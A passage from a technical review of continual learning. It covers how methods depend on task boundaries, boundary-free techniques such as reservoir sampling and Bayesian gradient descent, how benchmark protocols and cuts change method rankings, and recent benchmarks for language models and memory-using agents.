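HAT-CIR, the winner of the competition on repeated classes, trained two new networks on every task, so it had to know when each task began. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) notes that most continual learning methods also need to know the task boundaries, because they consolidate what they have learned at the end of a task. A robot's camera or a record of network traffic doesn't mark these boundaries. Task-agnostic tests, which withhold both task identities and boundaries, therefore rule out many methods in their standard form.

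According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a system can use a task identity to help choose its behaviour, and a task boundary to decide when to consolidate knowledge or reorganise stored experience.

### Which methods need a boundary, and when

EWC, SI and LwF all need a signal when one task ends and the next begins. If the signal comes late, the network has already begun to learn the next task, and EWC protects weights that have partly lost the old task. SI updates its running totals at every training step, but *Task-Free Continual Learning* points out that SI changes the penalty only at the end of a task.

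Multi-headed networks need a task label for each image, both in training and at test time, so task boundaries alone are not enough.

| Method | What it does when the task changes | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Computes importances and saves the weights | End of each task |
| SI | Turns its running totals into a penalty | End of each task |
| LwF | Copies the network | Start of each new task |
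| Separate output heads | Switches to another head | Task identity, in training and at test time |
| Replay with a quota per task | Divides the memory again | Task identity in training |
| Replay with reservoir sampling | Nothing | None |

Reservoir sampling fills a memory without using task boundaries. If the memory has room for M examples, the first M all go in. The program keeps each later example, the nth in the stream, with probability M/n, deleting a random stored example to make room. Every example seen so far then has the same probability, M/n, of being in the memory.

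To see why, take an older example that was in the memory with probability M/(n − 1) before the new one arrived. If it was there, the new example replaces it with probability (M/n) · (1/M) = 1/n, so the older example survives with probability (n − 1)/n. Multiplying M/(n − 1) by (n − 1)/n gives M/n. With room for 500 images, the 10,000th image enters with probability 5%, and each of the 9,999 earlier images is still there with the same probability. The memory is always a random sample of the whole stream so far, however many tasks it contained. The drawback is that a task ten times as long as another takes up about ten times as much of the memory.

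A replay memory with a quota per task needs task boundaries, but one filled by reservoir sampling does not. Korte and colleagues call replay the strongest case of dependence on boundaries, which is true only of the first kind. Some versions of replay also use boundaries in the loss. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, ER's weight on replayed images depended on the number of tasks so far, so that version could not run unchanged on a stream without boundaries.

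### What the labels reveal

In class-incremental training, the labels in a batch largely give away the current task. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* exploits this with a method called the "labels trick", which includes only the outputs for labels in the current batch in the loss. At test time, the network still chooses among all ten digits. The paper applied the trick to class-incremental Split MNIST with the set-up of Hsu and colleagues and averaged each result over ten runs:

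| Method | All outputs in the loss | Only outputs for labels in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training with plain gradient descent | 19.46% | 52.71% |
| Sequential training with Adam | 19.71% | 37.52% |
| EWC | 19.80% | 37.98% |
| SI | 19.67% | 58.44% |
| MAS | 19.52% | 60.43% |
| Joint training | 97.53% | – |

With the trick, training on new digits no longer pushes down the scores of old ones. The trick also separates methods that were tied. SI now leads EWC by 20 points, and EWC does no better than unprotected training with Adam. All of them remain far below joint training because they are still never trained to distinguish digits from different pairs.

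A class-incremental result can depend on whether the training program uses information that the labels already contain. Using the labels this way cannot help in domain-incremental training, where every task has the same labels.

### Detecting changes in the stream

A method that needs task boundaries can be adapted to look for them in the data. In *Task-Free Continual Learning*, Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars did this for MAS, which measures a weight's importance by how much the network's output changes when the weight changes. Their program tracks the mean and variance of the loss over the last few training steps. When both fall below set thresholds, the loss has reached a plateau and the network has probably learned the current data well, so the program updates the importances. It looks for another plateau only after the mean loss rises more than one standard deviation above its level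 on the last one, which suggests that the data have changed.

The program also keeps up to 100 examples with the highest loss. The network trains on these along with new data, and the program uses them to estimate the importances, since a few recent examples may not represent everything the network has learned. The method therefore combines regularisation and replay.

In the main experiment, a network learned to recognise actors by watching television series in order. An annotator told it only whether two consecutive sequences of faces showed the same person. On six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, ordinary online training raised accuracy by about 20% at first, but accuracy began to fall after the third episode. With the adapted version of MAS, accuracy kept rising and finally matched that of a network trained once on the same data in shuffled order. Training on the shuffled data many times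 gave an accuracy only 8% higher. On *Breaking Bad*, where lighting and locations vary more, the adapted MAS was up to twice as accurate as ordinary online training.

Aljundi and colleagues chose the settings on the first *Big Bang Theory* episode, which is closer to real use than tuning on the whole stream. They did not compare their method with EWC, LwF or a standard replay method, so the experiment shows that MAS can work without given boundaries but not how it would rank. Also, if the data drift so slowly that the loss never rises much, the detector will not trigger another update of the importances, even though the network may have learned a great deal since the last one.

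More recent detectors use large pretrained models. *LargeMonitor* passes the boundaries it detects to MVP, which can also run without them. At each detected boundary, MVP changes how many training steps it takes per batch, then gradually returns to the normal number.

*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) detects changes with the Fisher information, which EWC computes only after someone marks the end of a task. For each batch of text, the program estimates the directions in which a language model's outputs are most sensitive, compares them with directions saved from earlier batches, and scores the overlap from 0 to 1. If the overlap is high, it continues to train an existing set of added weights. If the overlap is moderate, it enlarges that set, and if it is low, it creates a new one. To reduce false alarms, the program reuses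 or creates a set only after two consecutive batches give the same result.

The method was competitive with methods that know the boundaries, while training fewer weights. Han, Zhang and colleagues stress that the phases it finds need not match human-labelled tasks. This makes sense, since two datasets with different names may require nearly the same changes to the model. But the thresholds still determine where one phase ends. More generally, Korte and colleagues point out that detectors using different criteria can find different boundaries in the same stream.

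### Updating after every batch

Other methods avoid the need for boundaries by consolidating continuously. The Bayesian version works especially naturally, because the belief about the weights after one batch can serve as the starting belief for the next. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* gives each weight a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which expresses how uncertain its value is. After each batch, the program moves the mean by

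μᵢ ← μᵢ − η · σᵢ² · gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to weight i, calculated over several random draws of the weights, and η is a learning rate. If σ is 0.06 for one weight and 0.006 for another, the same gradient moves the second weight a hundred times less. The program also reduces σ when the loss curves upwards around the current value, which usually means that a change in either direction would do harm. The method, called Bayesian gradient descent (BGD), thus protects important weights much as EWC does, but the protection builds up gradually.

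On domain-incremental Permuted MNIST, BGD performed about as well as SI and VCL, although only SI and VCL received task boundaries. Each task lasted 300 passes through its data. With only 20 passes, SI did better than the others, though the differences remained small.

*Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates* (Zeno, Golan and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to account for dependencies between the weights in a layer. After ten permutations, the extended version had lost about 2% in average accuracy, while the simpler version, which treats the weights as independent, reached about 88%. In a second test, one permutation gradually replaced the next, so there were no exact boundaries. The extended version then lost less than 1%, and the simpler one reached about 94%. The second test also used hidden layers of 200 units instead of 100, so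 these results do not prove that gradual changes are easier to learn.

To include existing methods, Zeno and colleagues made online EWC and MAS recompute their importances at every training step, which would be too slow for many other methods. Both did worse than the new method in the test with abrupt changes. The extended version also needs a lot of computation, since it draws 2,500 sets of random weights at each step, compared with ten for the simpler version. Although the learner received no information about the tasks, the experimenters chose each method's settings to maximise average accuracy over all ten of them.

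These results also come from a benchmark on which regularisation usually does well. On class-incremental Split MNIST, BGD scored 19.64%, the same as EWC and SI. Removing the need for task boundaries does not by itself teach a method to tell old classes from new ones.

Lässig, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2023), in *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization*, limit which units can learn at any moment. During training, their network feeds its output error back to every layer until the activity settles. They silence a fixed share of the units in each layer and change the ordinary incoming weights of only the active ones. Additional connections within each layer learn which units should not be active together. Different digits therefore tend to use different units, so learning a new digit changes fewer of the weights used for old ones. Neither the silencing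 nor the additional connections helped much alone.

They compared this method with EWC and SI on Split MNIST over a wide range of learning rates, using five random seeds. Results at a single learning rate can mislead, because a network that learns little also forgets little. In the domain-incremental version, the new method did about as well as EWC. SI reached a higher peak accuracy, but the new method stayed above 70% over a wider range of learning rates. In the class-incremental version, the new method beat both, but EWC and SI barely improve on unprotected training there. The advantage shrank when the tasks came from different datasets.

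### A 2026 test with blurred boundaries

*Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* uses a harder stream called Si-Blurry. Half of the classes appear in only one task each. The other half have a main task, but 10% of their images are scattered across all the tasks. The learner sees each image once and is not told when the task changes. All methods start from the same vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet. The paper's method, SinglePrompt, learns one prompt in each of the first five layers. MISA, the previous best method, trains its prompts before the stream begins. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

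| Method | Stored images | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0 | 52.83 | 31.04 | 20.72 |
| LwF | 0 | 36.53 | 27.47 | 20.62 |
| DualPrompt | 0 | 56.82 | 48.72 | 29.24 |
| MVP | 0 | 62.59 | 52.78 | 31.96 |
| MISA | 0 | 80.98 | 74.84 | 43.92 |
| SinglePrompt | 0 | 87.53 | 82.87 | 58.88 |
| ER | 500 | 60.68 | 40.60 | 28.85 |
| ER-ACE | 500 | 72.07 | 56.82 | 36.59 |
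| SinglePrompt | 500 | 85.61 | 74.45 | 53.45 |

ER leads EWC by only about eight points on CIFAR-100, far less than in most class-incremental tests. The pretrained network and the returning classes may both narrow the gap. The standard forms of EWC and LwF also require task boundaries, so their scores here depend partly on when the experimenters triggered consolidation.

SinglePrompt does not need task boundaries, but it uses the labels to restrict the loss to the classes present in the current batch, as the labels trick does. Without this restriction, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls from 87.53% to 51.81%, and its forgetting rises from 5.89 to 48.19 points. The prompts matter much less. In a separate experiment, choosing among ten prompts by their similarity to the image gave 82.12% accuracy, choosing at random gave 81.85%, and using only one gave 82.38%. Much of the accuracy on this stream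 therefore comes from how the network trains its output layer.

The restriction may also explain why storing 500 images lowers SinglePrompt's accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-100 and eight on Tiny-ImageNet. Replayed images add old classes to each batch, so the loss covers more outputs, and a small memory represents those classes poorly.

### One stream cut in three ways

SinglePrompt trains without task boundaries but reports final accuracy and forgetting as averages over tasks. Calculating these averages requires knowing which images belong to each task. Si-Blurry provides this grouping, but an experimenter using a recorded stream would have to choose it.

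Filat and colleagues measured how much this decision can matter. Their data cover 40 weeks of traffic at a Czech internet provider, summarised every ten minutes for 100 network addresses. A small transformer uses two days of measurements to predict the average duration of connections in the next ten minutes. They cut the record into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives roughly 31, 9 or 6 tasks. All three lengths leave a remainder of two when divided by seven, so that the tasks line up with the days of the week in a similar way. They trained four methods on each version. The table gives the average squared error multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

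| Method | 9 days | 30 days | 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 |
| ER | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 |
| LwF | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 |

Forgetting, here the final error on a task minus the lowest earlier error, changes as well:

| Method | 9 days | 30 days | 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| ER | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
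| EWC | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| LwF | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

With 30-day tasks, the network appears to forget almost nothing even without a continual learning method, so using one seems unnecessary. With 44-day tasks, the network forgets a good deal without such a method, while networks trained with EWC or LwF end with slightly lower errors on old tasks than at any earlier stage. EWC ranks last with 9-day tasks and first with 44-day tasks.

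The two measures also rank the methods differently. At 44 days, ER forgets less than half as much as sequential training but has a slightly higher final error. The reported backward transfer implies that ER's error just after learning each task averaged about 29, compared with about 26 for sequential training, so ER learned the new tasks less well.

The changes in ranking are less certain than the changes in forgetting. At 9 days, all four methods lie within 0.9 of each other, and LwF leads sequential training by only 0.01. At 30 days, they lie within 0.4, and LwF leads by 0.06. Filat and colleagues don't report how results vary between random seeds. Their standard deviations describe differences between the three cuts or between network addresses, so we can't tell from them whether such small gaps would appear again in a second run. The evidence also comes from only one kind of data and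 four methods.

Errors are also hard to compare across cuts, because the program divides the target values in each task by the largest value in that task's training data. If a prediction is off by 5 and the largest value is 100, the rescaled squared error is (5/100)² = 0.0025, or 2.5 in the units of the table. If a longer task includes a spike of 200, the same mistake counts as only 0.625. The jump from 10.88 to 30.88 for ER therefore mixes a change in accuracy with a change of scale. The test data also differ between cuts, since the program reserves 10% of every task for testing. Comparisons between methods within one column avoid both problems.

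### Sensitivity to small shifts in the boundaries

Filat and colleagues also propose a way to check a cut before training any model, called boundary-profile sensitivity. The program first measures how much the data differ between each pair of neighbouring tasks, then between pairs of tasks further apart. These two collections of distances form the cut's profile. The program then moves every boundary at random by up to one day, calculates the new profile, and measures its distance from the original:

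D = √(½ · Dₙ² + ½ · D_f²),

where Dₙ is the change in the distances between neighbouring tasks and D_f is the change for tasks further apart. The average of D over many random shifts is the sensitivity. A high value means that the tasks would look different if someone had placed the boundaries slightly earlier or later. This can happen when a short burst of traffic lies close to a boundary, because a small shift moves the burst into the neighbouring task.

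The average sensitivity was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks. The order stayed the same when all the boundaries moved by two days. This is partly expected, because one day is 11% of a 9-day task but only 2% of a 44-day task.

The measure does not predict the training results. The 44-day cut is the least sensitive, yet it has by far the highest errors and the most forgetting under unprotected training. The distances between whole profiles do not predict the results any better. The 30- and 44-day cuts have the most similar profiles, with a distance of 0.75, but their errors differ by 16 to 20 points. The 9- and 30-day cuts are further apart, at 0.85, but their errors differ by less than three points. The measure may still be useful for its narrower purpose of detecting arbitrary boundaries. Testing that would require training models on the slightly shifted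 cuts, which the study does not do.

### What should change when only the boundaries move

Korte and colleagues predict that moving task boundaries that a method never uses in training will change its forgetting and transfer scores but not its accuracy on any example.

An invented example shows why. A single-headed network goes once through a stream with four equally long stretches, A to D, and the experimenter tests it after each one:

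| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| After B | 0.60 | 0.90 | – | – |
| After C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | – |
| After D | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If each stretch counts as a task, forgetting is 0.50 on A, 0.40 on B and 0.30 on C, which averages 0.40. If the experimenter instead combines A with B and C with D, accuracy on the first combined task is 0.75 when it ends and 0.45 at the end of the stream, so forgetting is 0.30. The network is the same, but the second calculation leaves out what the network forgot about A while learning B and about C while learning D.

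Final average accuracy is 0.60 in both cases because the tasks are equally large, but it can change when task sizes differ. If A is one task and B, C and D together form the other, the average over tasks is (0.40 + 0.67)/2, or about 0.53, although the network still classifies 60% of the test examples correctly. Averaging over examples instead of tasks would avoid this discrepancy.

The results of Filat and colleagues do not test the prediction, although Korte and colleagues cite them as consistent with it. Moving the boundaries changed both the errors and forgetting, even under sequential training, which has no explicit mechanism that uses boundaries. But the training program went through each task's data repeatedly and rescaled the targets by task, so moving the boundaries also changed the order in which the network received the data and the values it had to predict.

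Korte and colleagues' own experiments have a similar limitation. They used two small networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher's weights moved along a continuous path, so the function it computed changed gradually, and the student learned to reproduce its outputs. To create tasks, they stopped the teacher at 5, 10 or 50 points along the path and generated training data at each one. They always generated 10,000 examples in total across all tasks, and the student went through each task's data ten times.

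With more tasks, the student ended with larger errors on the parts of the path least like the final task but remembered the more similar parts better, even if it had learned them early on. Presenting 50 tasks in reverse order reversed the pattern of errors along the path, and shuffling them removed it. These results held on average over five random initializations of the student. But a student with five tasks is trained on the teacher at only five points, while one with 50 tasks is also trained on many functions in between. Changing the number of tasks therefore changed the training data as well as the boundaries, so the prediction has only been argued for, not tested directly. A direct test would take little compute, since the experimenter could train one single-headed network in a single pass, save copies along the way, and calculate the scores under several sets of boundaries.

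Another option is a score that does not require task boundaries. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* reports final accuracy and forgetting, but also tests the network at regular intervals on all the classes seen so far and averages the results over the whole stream. This average still depends on the order in which classes arrive. When the share of CIFAR-100 classes confined to a single task rose from none to all, SinglePrompt's average went up from 83.26% to 89.63%, while its final accuracy fell from 88.15% to 86.89%. The average probably rose because the early tests covered fewer classes and were therefore easier. SinglePrompt beat MISA on both scores at every setting, so the choice of score did not change how these two methods ranked.

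## What reviews of benchmarks show about current practice

Experiments can show that changing one condition reorders the methods, but reviews of benchmarks and published papers are needed to show which conditions researchers usually choose and whether readers can find out what they were. Because reviews are observational, they cannot show how a method would have ranked under another protocol.

### What 14 benchmarks specify

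Korte and colleagues reviewed 14 benchmarks: three classical image benchmarks (Split MNIST, Split CIFAR-100 and Permuted MNIST), five purpose-built streams such as CORe50 and CLEAR, two robotics benchmarks, and four from the era of large pretrained models. For each benchmark, they checked which of six properties its standard protocol specifies. They chose widely used examples and call the selection illustrative, so the counts below cannot show how often protocols across the field omit a property.

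| Property | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How varied is the experience within a task? | Specified in 1 of 14 |
| Order and exposure | Do data arrive in blocks, in a single pass, or otherwise? | Specified in all 14 |
| Similarity | How closely related are the tasks? | Often a rule for building tasks, rarely a degree of relatedness |
| Change | Do the data change abruptly or gradually? | Specified in 12 of 14 |
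| Task identity | Does the model receive it at test time? | Fixed in all 14, though not always stated |
| Boundaries | Does the learner know when tasks change? | Fixed in all 14, though not always stated |

The gaps mostly concern the data, while the scenarios mostly concern the information the model receives. A reader who knows that a task has ten classes still doesn't know how varied their images are. A "task" can be anything from telling two handwritten digits apart to learning a whole instruction dataset. Only two benchmarks give more detail about task similarity. One, for continued training of language models, labels its two shifts as weak or strong. The other, Continual World, reports how much learning each robot task helps with each of the others, but only for one reference agent.

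Split CIFAR-100 is the most familiar example of studies dividing the same dataset differently, with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task. Two studies that use ten classes per task may still train on different sequences, because researchers usually assign classes to tasks at random for each run. Averaging over runs reduces the effect of a lucky draw, but it doesn't show whether a method does better when the classes in a task are alike or unrelated. In the LibContinual experiments, regrouping the same 50 classes moved RanPAC from second to eleventh place.

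A benchmark's name often doesn't specify the scenario either. For Permuted MNIST, a reader has to infer the scenario from the fact that all the tasks share an output layer.

Korte and colleagues also found no benchmark that varies how abruptly the data change while holding fixed how they are presented, or the reverse. Most benchmarks with abrupt changes let the model go through each block of data repeatedly. CLAD-C, a stream of driving images, combines sudden changes with a single pass. If a method does well on Split CIFAR-100 and badly on CLAD-C, the cause could be the single pass, the driving images, or the mixture of sudden and gradual changes.

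The review covers standard protocols, not the papers that use them. Those papers may report details that the original benchmark left open, or omit details that it specified.

### The shift towards class-incremental tests

A major 2019 survey, *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues), still focused on the task-incremental scenario. It compared 11 methods and four baselines on classification tasks with clear boundaries. A year later, *Class-incremental learning* (2020) surveyed methods for the class-incremental scenario and compared their performance.

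The class-incremental scenario spread partly because it is convenient to set up. Cossu and colleagues point out that researchers can quickly build a class-incremental test from any existing large collection of labelled images. Some researchers also argued that tests should stop supplying task labels, partly because the task-incremental scenario seemed too easy.

The domain-incremental scenario became less popular for a different reason. Researchers had regularly studied it with Permuted MNIST, but many came to see scrambled pixels as too artificial. The datasets that replaced Permuted MNIST were mostly image collections split by class, which are poorly suited to domain-incremental tests. In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues wrote that this scenario "might be the least studied" of the three, though they hoped newer, more realistic datasets would revive interest in it.

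In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues described sequences of classification tasks that share no classes as the dominant set-up, and the only one in which many methods are compared. They object to papers claiming state-of-the-art results in continual learning based on this set-up alone.

The direction of the shift is credible, but these sources do not measure its size. The 2022 and 2025 statements are expert judgements not based on a count of papers. They are also not fully independent, since Tuytelaars co-wrote both papers and the 2019 survey.

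Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, counted papers by the resources each paper allowed, not by scenario. They searched the titles of papers at four major conferences in 2022 and 2023 for words such as "continual", "incremental" and "forgetting", and found 77 relevant papers. All but three limited the number of stored examples. Most of the 77 stored no raw examples, and many others kept only a small fraction of the data. More than half did not mention how much computation their methods needed.

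This habit favours some methods over others. One of the three exceptions, the study by Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, found that plain replay beat more elaborate methods when every method could store all the data but had little time to train. Papers that follow the usual practice do not test that condition.

### How well the usual limits match applications

Verwimp and colleagues compared these habits with five practical problems that require continual learning:

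- **Model editing** corrects particular mistakes or outdated facts. The aim is to do so cheaply without damaging other knowledge, and memory is not inherently limited.
- **Personalisation and specialisation** adapt a general model to a user or a field. Old data are usually available if the training happens on the original server.
- **On-device learning** runs on small machines such as household robots, where memory and computing power are both scarce.
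- **Faster retraining** aims to match a model trained from scratch at a lower computing cost.
- **Reinforcement learning** produces changing data because the agent's own behaviour changes. Its experience is expensive to collect, so researchers often store millions of examples.

Only on-device learning inherently requires the tight memory limits that most papers impose. Deleting old data does not fully solve privacy problems, because an attacker can sometimes recover training examples from the model.

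The applications also raise the question of how to weight old and new data in the final score. Verwimp and colleagues describe a language model trained on news up to 2017 and then updated on articles from 2018 and 2019. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell by 10% on the new years but rose by 5% on all the earlier ones. With every year weighted equally, the update made the model worse. For a news service that mostly handles current articles, the update would probably be an improvement. Final average accuracy likewise gives every task equal weight, however often the task will occur in use.

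In model editing, the old answer may even be wrong now. If a test's answer key still names a former head of government, the test will count a correct update as forgetting.

### Problems that do not divide into classes

Mitchell and colleagues argue that methods designed for class-based tests may fail elsewhere. One of their four examples is a box-pushing robot, which has no natural list of tasks.

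In the first, a model recognizes facial expressions by predicting which of 12 muscle regions are active. iCaRL selects the images it stores separately for each class, but here each image has 12 labels. Treating every combination of labels as a class gives 2¹² = 4,096 classes. With 32 regions there would be about 4.3 billion, far more than the number of images.

The second example is a robot arm whose hand must stay on the surface of an imaginary sphere to avoid collisions. EWC keeps important weights close to their old values, but a small change in the weights can still move the hand off the sphere. This could make the robot unsafe while barely increasing its average error.

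The third comes from the strategy game StarCraft II. Experienced players block the entrance to their base because an opponent might attack early, even though few opponents do. A replay memory stores games that took place, so it may contain hardly any examples of the early attacks that the block is meant to stop.

These arguments are conceptual, with no supporting experiments. They concern straightforward uses of each method, which a designer could adapt. Mitchell and colleagues themselves suggest training the robot in a space where every output is valid. Still, the examples show why a high rank on Split CIFAR-100 may not carry over to such problems. For instance, iCaRL's rule for choosing images has no obvious meaning when the data contain no classes.

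### Language models

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind classical continual learning: learning happens in a training stage before deployment, the weights hold what the model has learned, and gradient-based training on supplied data changes those weights. The image tests in the earlier sections largely follow this pattern. Newer systems can depart from all three, for example by saving notes or reusable skills while they work and leaving the weights unchanged.

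The three scenarios still describe part of continual learning for language models. A language model uses the same output vocabulary for every task, and the prompt usually makes clear what kind of answer it should give. Training it on a series of instruction datasets is therefore closest to task-incremental learning, since the 2022 definition includes cases where the context makes the task obvious. Continual pre-training, in which a model trained on one body of text is then trained on another, is closer to domain-incremental learning because the model always predicts the next token and isn't given the source of the text. Class-incremental learning has no direct counterpart unless the model must choose from a growing list of labels.

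But these labels omit conditions that strongly affect the results. Korte and colleagues describe experiments by Ibrahim and others in which a model trained first on a general text collection, then on either a similar one or a German one. The German collection required more replay to limit forgetting to the same extent. When a new collection arrived as a mixture of subjects, continual pre-training matched full retraining, but it did poorly when the same collection arrived one subject at a time. All these tests would count as domain-incremental.

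Deciding what to test for forgetting also becomes harder. TRACE, a benchmark in which a language model is trained on a series of datasets, also measures general ability, instruction following and safety, and Hou and colleagues report that all three deteriorate. They also cite Zheng and others, who found that some apparent forgetting is recoverable because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the old task. The ranking of two methods could therefore depend on whether the test allows a little retraining first.

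Learning a new domain also differs from learning a new ability. A model that answers questions about photographs enters a new domain if it starts to receive medical scans, but it needs a new ability if it has to search a collection for a matching picture. ReCALL, by Hou and colleagues, gives an example of a new ability, where turning a model that generates text about images into a search model can weaken its detailed reasoning. ReCALL is not a sequential continual learning benchmark, so it does not show whether methods rank differently for new domains and new abilities. Korte and colleagues similarly distinguish continual pre-training, which changes the source of the data, from alignment, which trains a model to behave as people want and changes the training objective. A forgetting score that covers both stages mixes the effects of these two changes.

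At least one result hints that rankings from small image models may not carry over to large language models. According to Verwimp and colleagues, Xiang and others found that parameter regularisation reduced forgetting in a large language model more effectively than functional regularisation. In the 2022 image comparison, LwF, which uses functional regularisation, scored higher in all six tests than EWC, which uses parameter regularisation. The studies differ in model, data and scenario, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of these.

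### Agents that learn without changing their weights

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a database or a command line. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies these tools and can save information between problems. Recent agent benchmarks test whether this saved information improves the agent's performance on later problems.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) replaces classes and task identities with a hidden structure that many problems share. In one of its six domains, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the tables and formats change, so the agent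 must notice that some of its knowledge is out of date.

The benchmark has two main scores. Reward measures how well the agent does with its accumulated experience. Gain compares this with the same agent when it starts every problem afresh:

gain = (average with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without).

Suppose the maximum score is 1. An agent that improves from 0.60 to 0.65 gains 0.05 of a possible 0.40, or 12.5%. An agent that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 0.20 of a possible 0.80, or 25%. The second agent learns more from experience, even though its scores are lower.

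The simplest system in the comparison, in-context learning, keeps the full record of earlier problems in the model's input. In the notepad system, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, while ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code and Codex are general agent harnesses that compress long conversations. The table shows selected results, averaged over the six domains. Reward is rescaled so that GPT-5.4 without experience scores zero.

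| Model | System | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | In-context learning | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | In-context learning | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.3 |
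| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | In-context learning | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2% | 9.4% | $13.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. The evidence is strong for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where in-context learning beats the notepad by 19 points in reward and seven in gain. With GPT-5.4, however, Mem0 trails in-context learning by five points in reward but ties it in gain, and the confidence intervals overlap on both scores. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad scores higher than in-context learning on both, though the intervals again overlap. The ranking of the GPT-5.4 systems also depends on the score used, with the notepad third of five by reward and last by gain.

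A third way of scoring separates the gain on the first problem after a change in the environment from the gain on later problems. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gains most on the first problem, which measures how well old knowledge carries over. In-context learning and Claude Code gain most on later problems, which measure how quickly an agent adapts. A stream with more frequent changes might therefore favour the notepad.

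Asawa and colleagues blame the memory systems' poor results on false generalisations and outdated beliefs. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) cites similar evidence that when a language model repeatedly rewrites a memory, the memory first improves and then becomes less useful, and that keeping the original records can work about as well. But the streams in Continual Learning Bench contain only tens of problems, and a much longer record might not fit in the model's input. The experiments also include no method that updates weights, so they cannot show how EWC or replay would compare.

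### Feedback and a second attempt

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a test built from 120 sequences of professional assignments. Each sequence has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one sequence, the agent lists the bug fixes that affect a company's chip design, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, and later adapts and tests the fixes. The agent's weights stay fixed, but it can keep memories and skills from one sequence to the next.

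Every agent took the full test twice. In the first run, it had one attempt per level and received no diagnostic feedback. In the second, after a failed attempt, it received feedback on the type of error and could revise once. The table gives the percentage of all 600 levels passed.

| Harness and model | One attempt | Feedback and a second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.17% | 47.67% |
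| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.83% | 33.17% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.00% | 40.17% |
| Hermes-Agent, Qwen3.8-Max | 25.67% | 26.67% |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.33% | 33.67% |
| Hermes-Agent, Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 20.33% | 30.00% |

Sonnet 5 scores just below GPT-5.6-Sol with one attempt and seven points above it with two. Qwen3.8-Max ranks first of the six models in the Hermes-Agent harness with one attempt, but fifth with two. Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences between the one-attempt scores may be noise. Qwen's fall in rank is less likely to be noise, because the second attempt added one point to its score and almost ten to Doubao's.

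The scoring rule also affects how models rank. An agent that fails the first level receives no credit for the other four, even if it could have passed them. With one attempt, Qwen passes the first level in 71% of sequences, the most of any model in that harness, but completes only 2.5% of sequences, the fewest. It therefore ranks first by levels passed and last by completed sequences, although the second ranking is based on a handful of completions per model.

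Continual Learning Bench included a run in which the agent lost its saved knowledge before each new sequence, but this test did not. This test's scores therefore do not separate the effect of earlier experience from the ability the agent started with. The second attempt does not separate them either, because it adds feedback and extra work on the same assignment.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that such comparisons should be standard, because a memory can contain the right fact without improving what the agent does. The agent must keep the information, find it, and use it to do better. Tests of recall alone could rank a system highly for storing facts it never uses. The proposed protocol measures the agent's advantage over one without the experience, then measures it again after a delay and further learning. If the advantage falls from 20 points to 5, the agent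 has retained 25% of its gain.

Resets can also make a test easier in ways that a report may not mention. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* argues that a continual agent should experience one uninterrupted stream, because a reset can restore used-up resources or undo the damage from a bad decision. Continual Learning Exam restores the files and application databases at the start of every sequence, so a mistake in one sequence cannot damage the environment of the next. Using resets only in a separate comparison run would avoid this problem, because the tested agent would never experience them.

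## The case for reporting several protocols and the objections to it

Critics of current practice agree that one score under a loosely described protocol is not enough. Most ask researchers to describe their protocol more fully. Fewer ask them to test each method under several protocols, which requires more experiments and is more controversial.

### What each critic asks for

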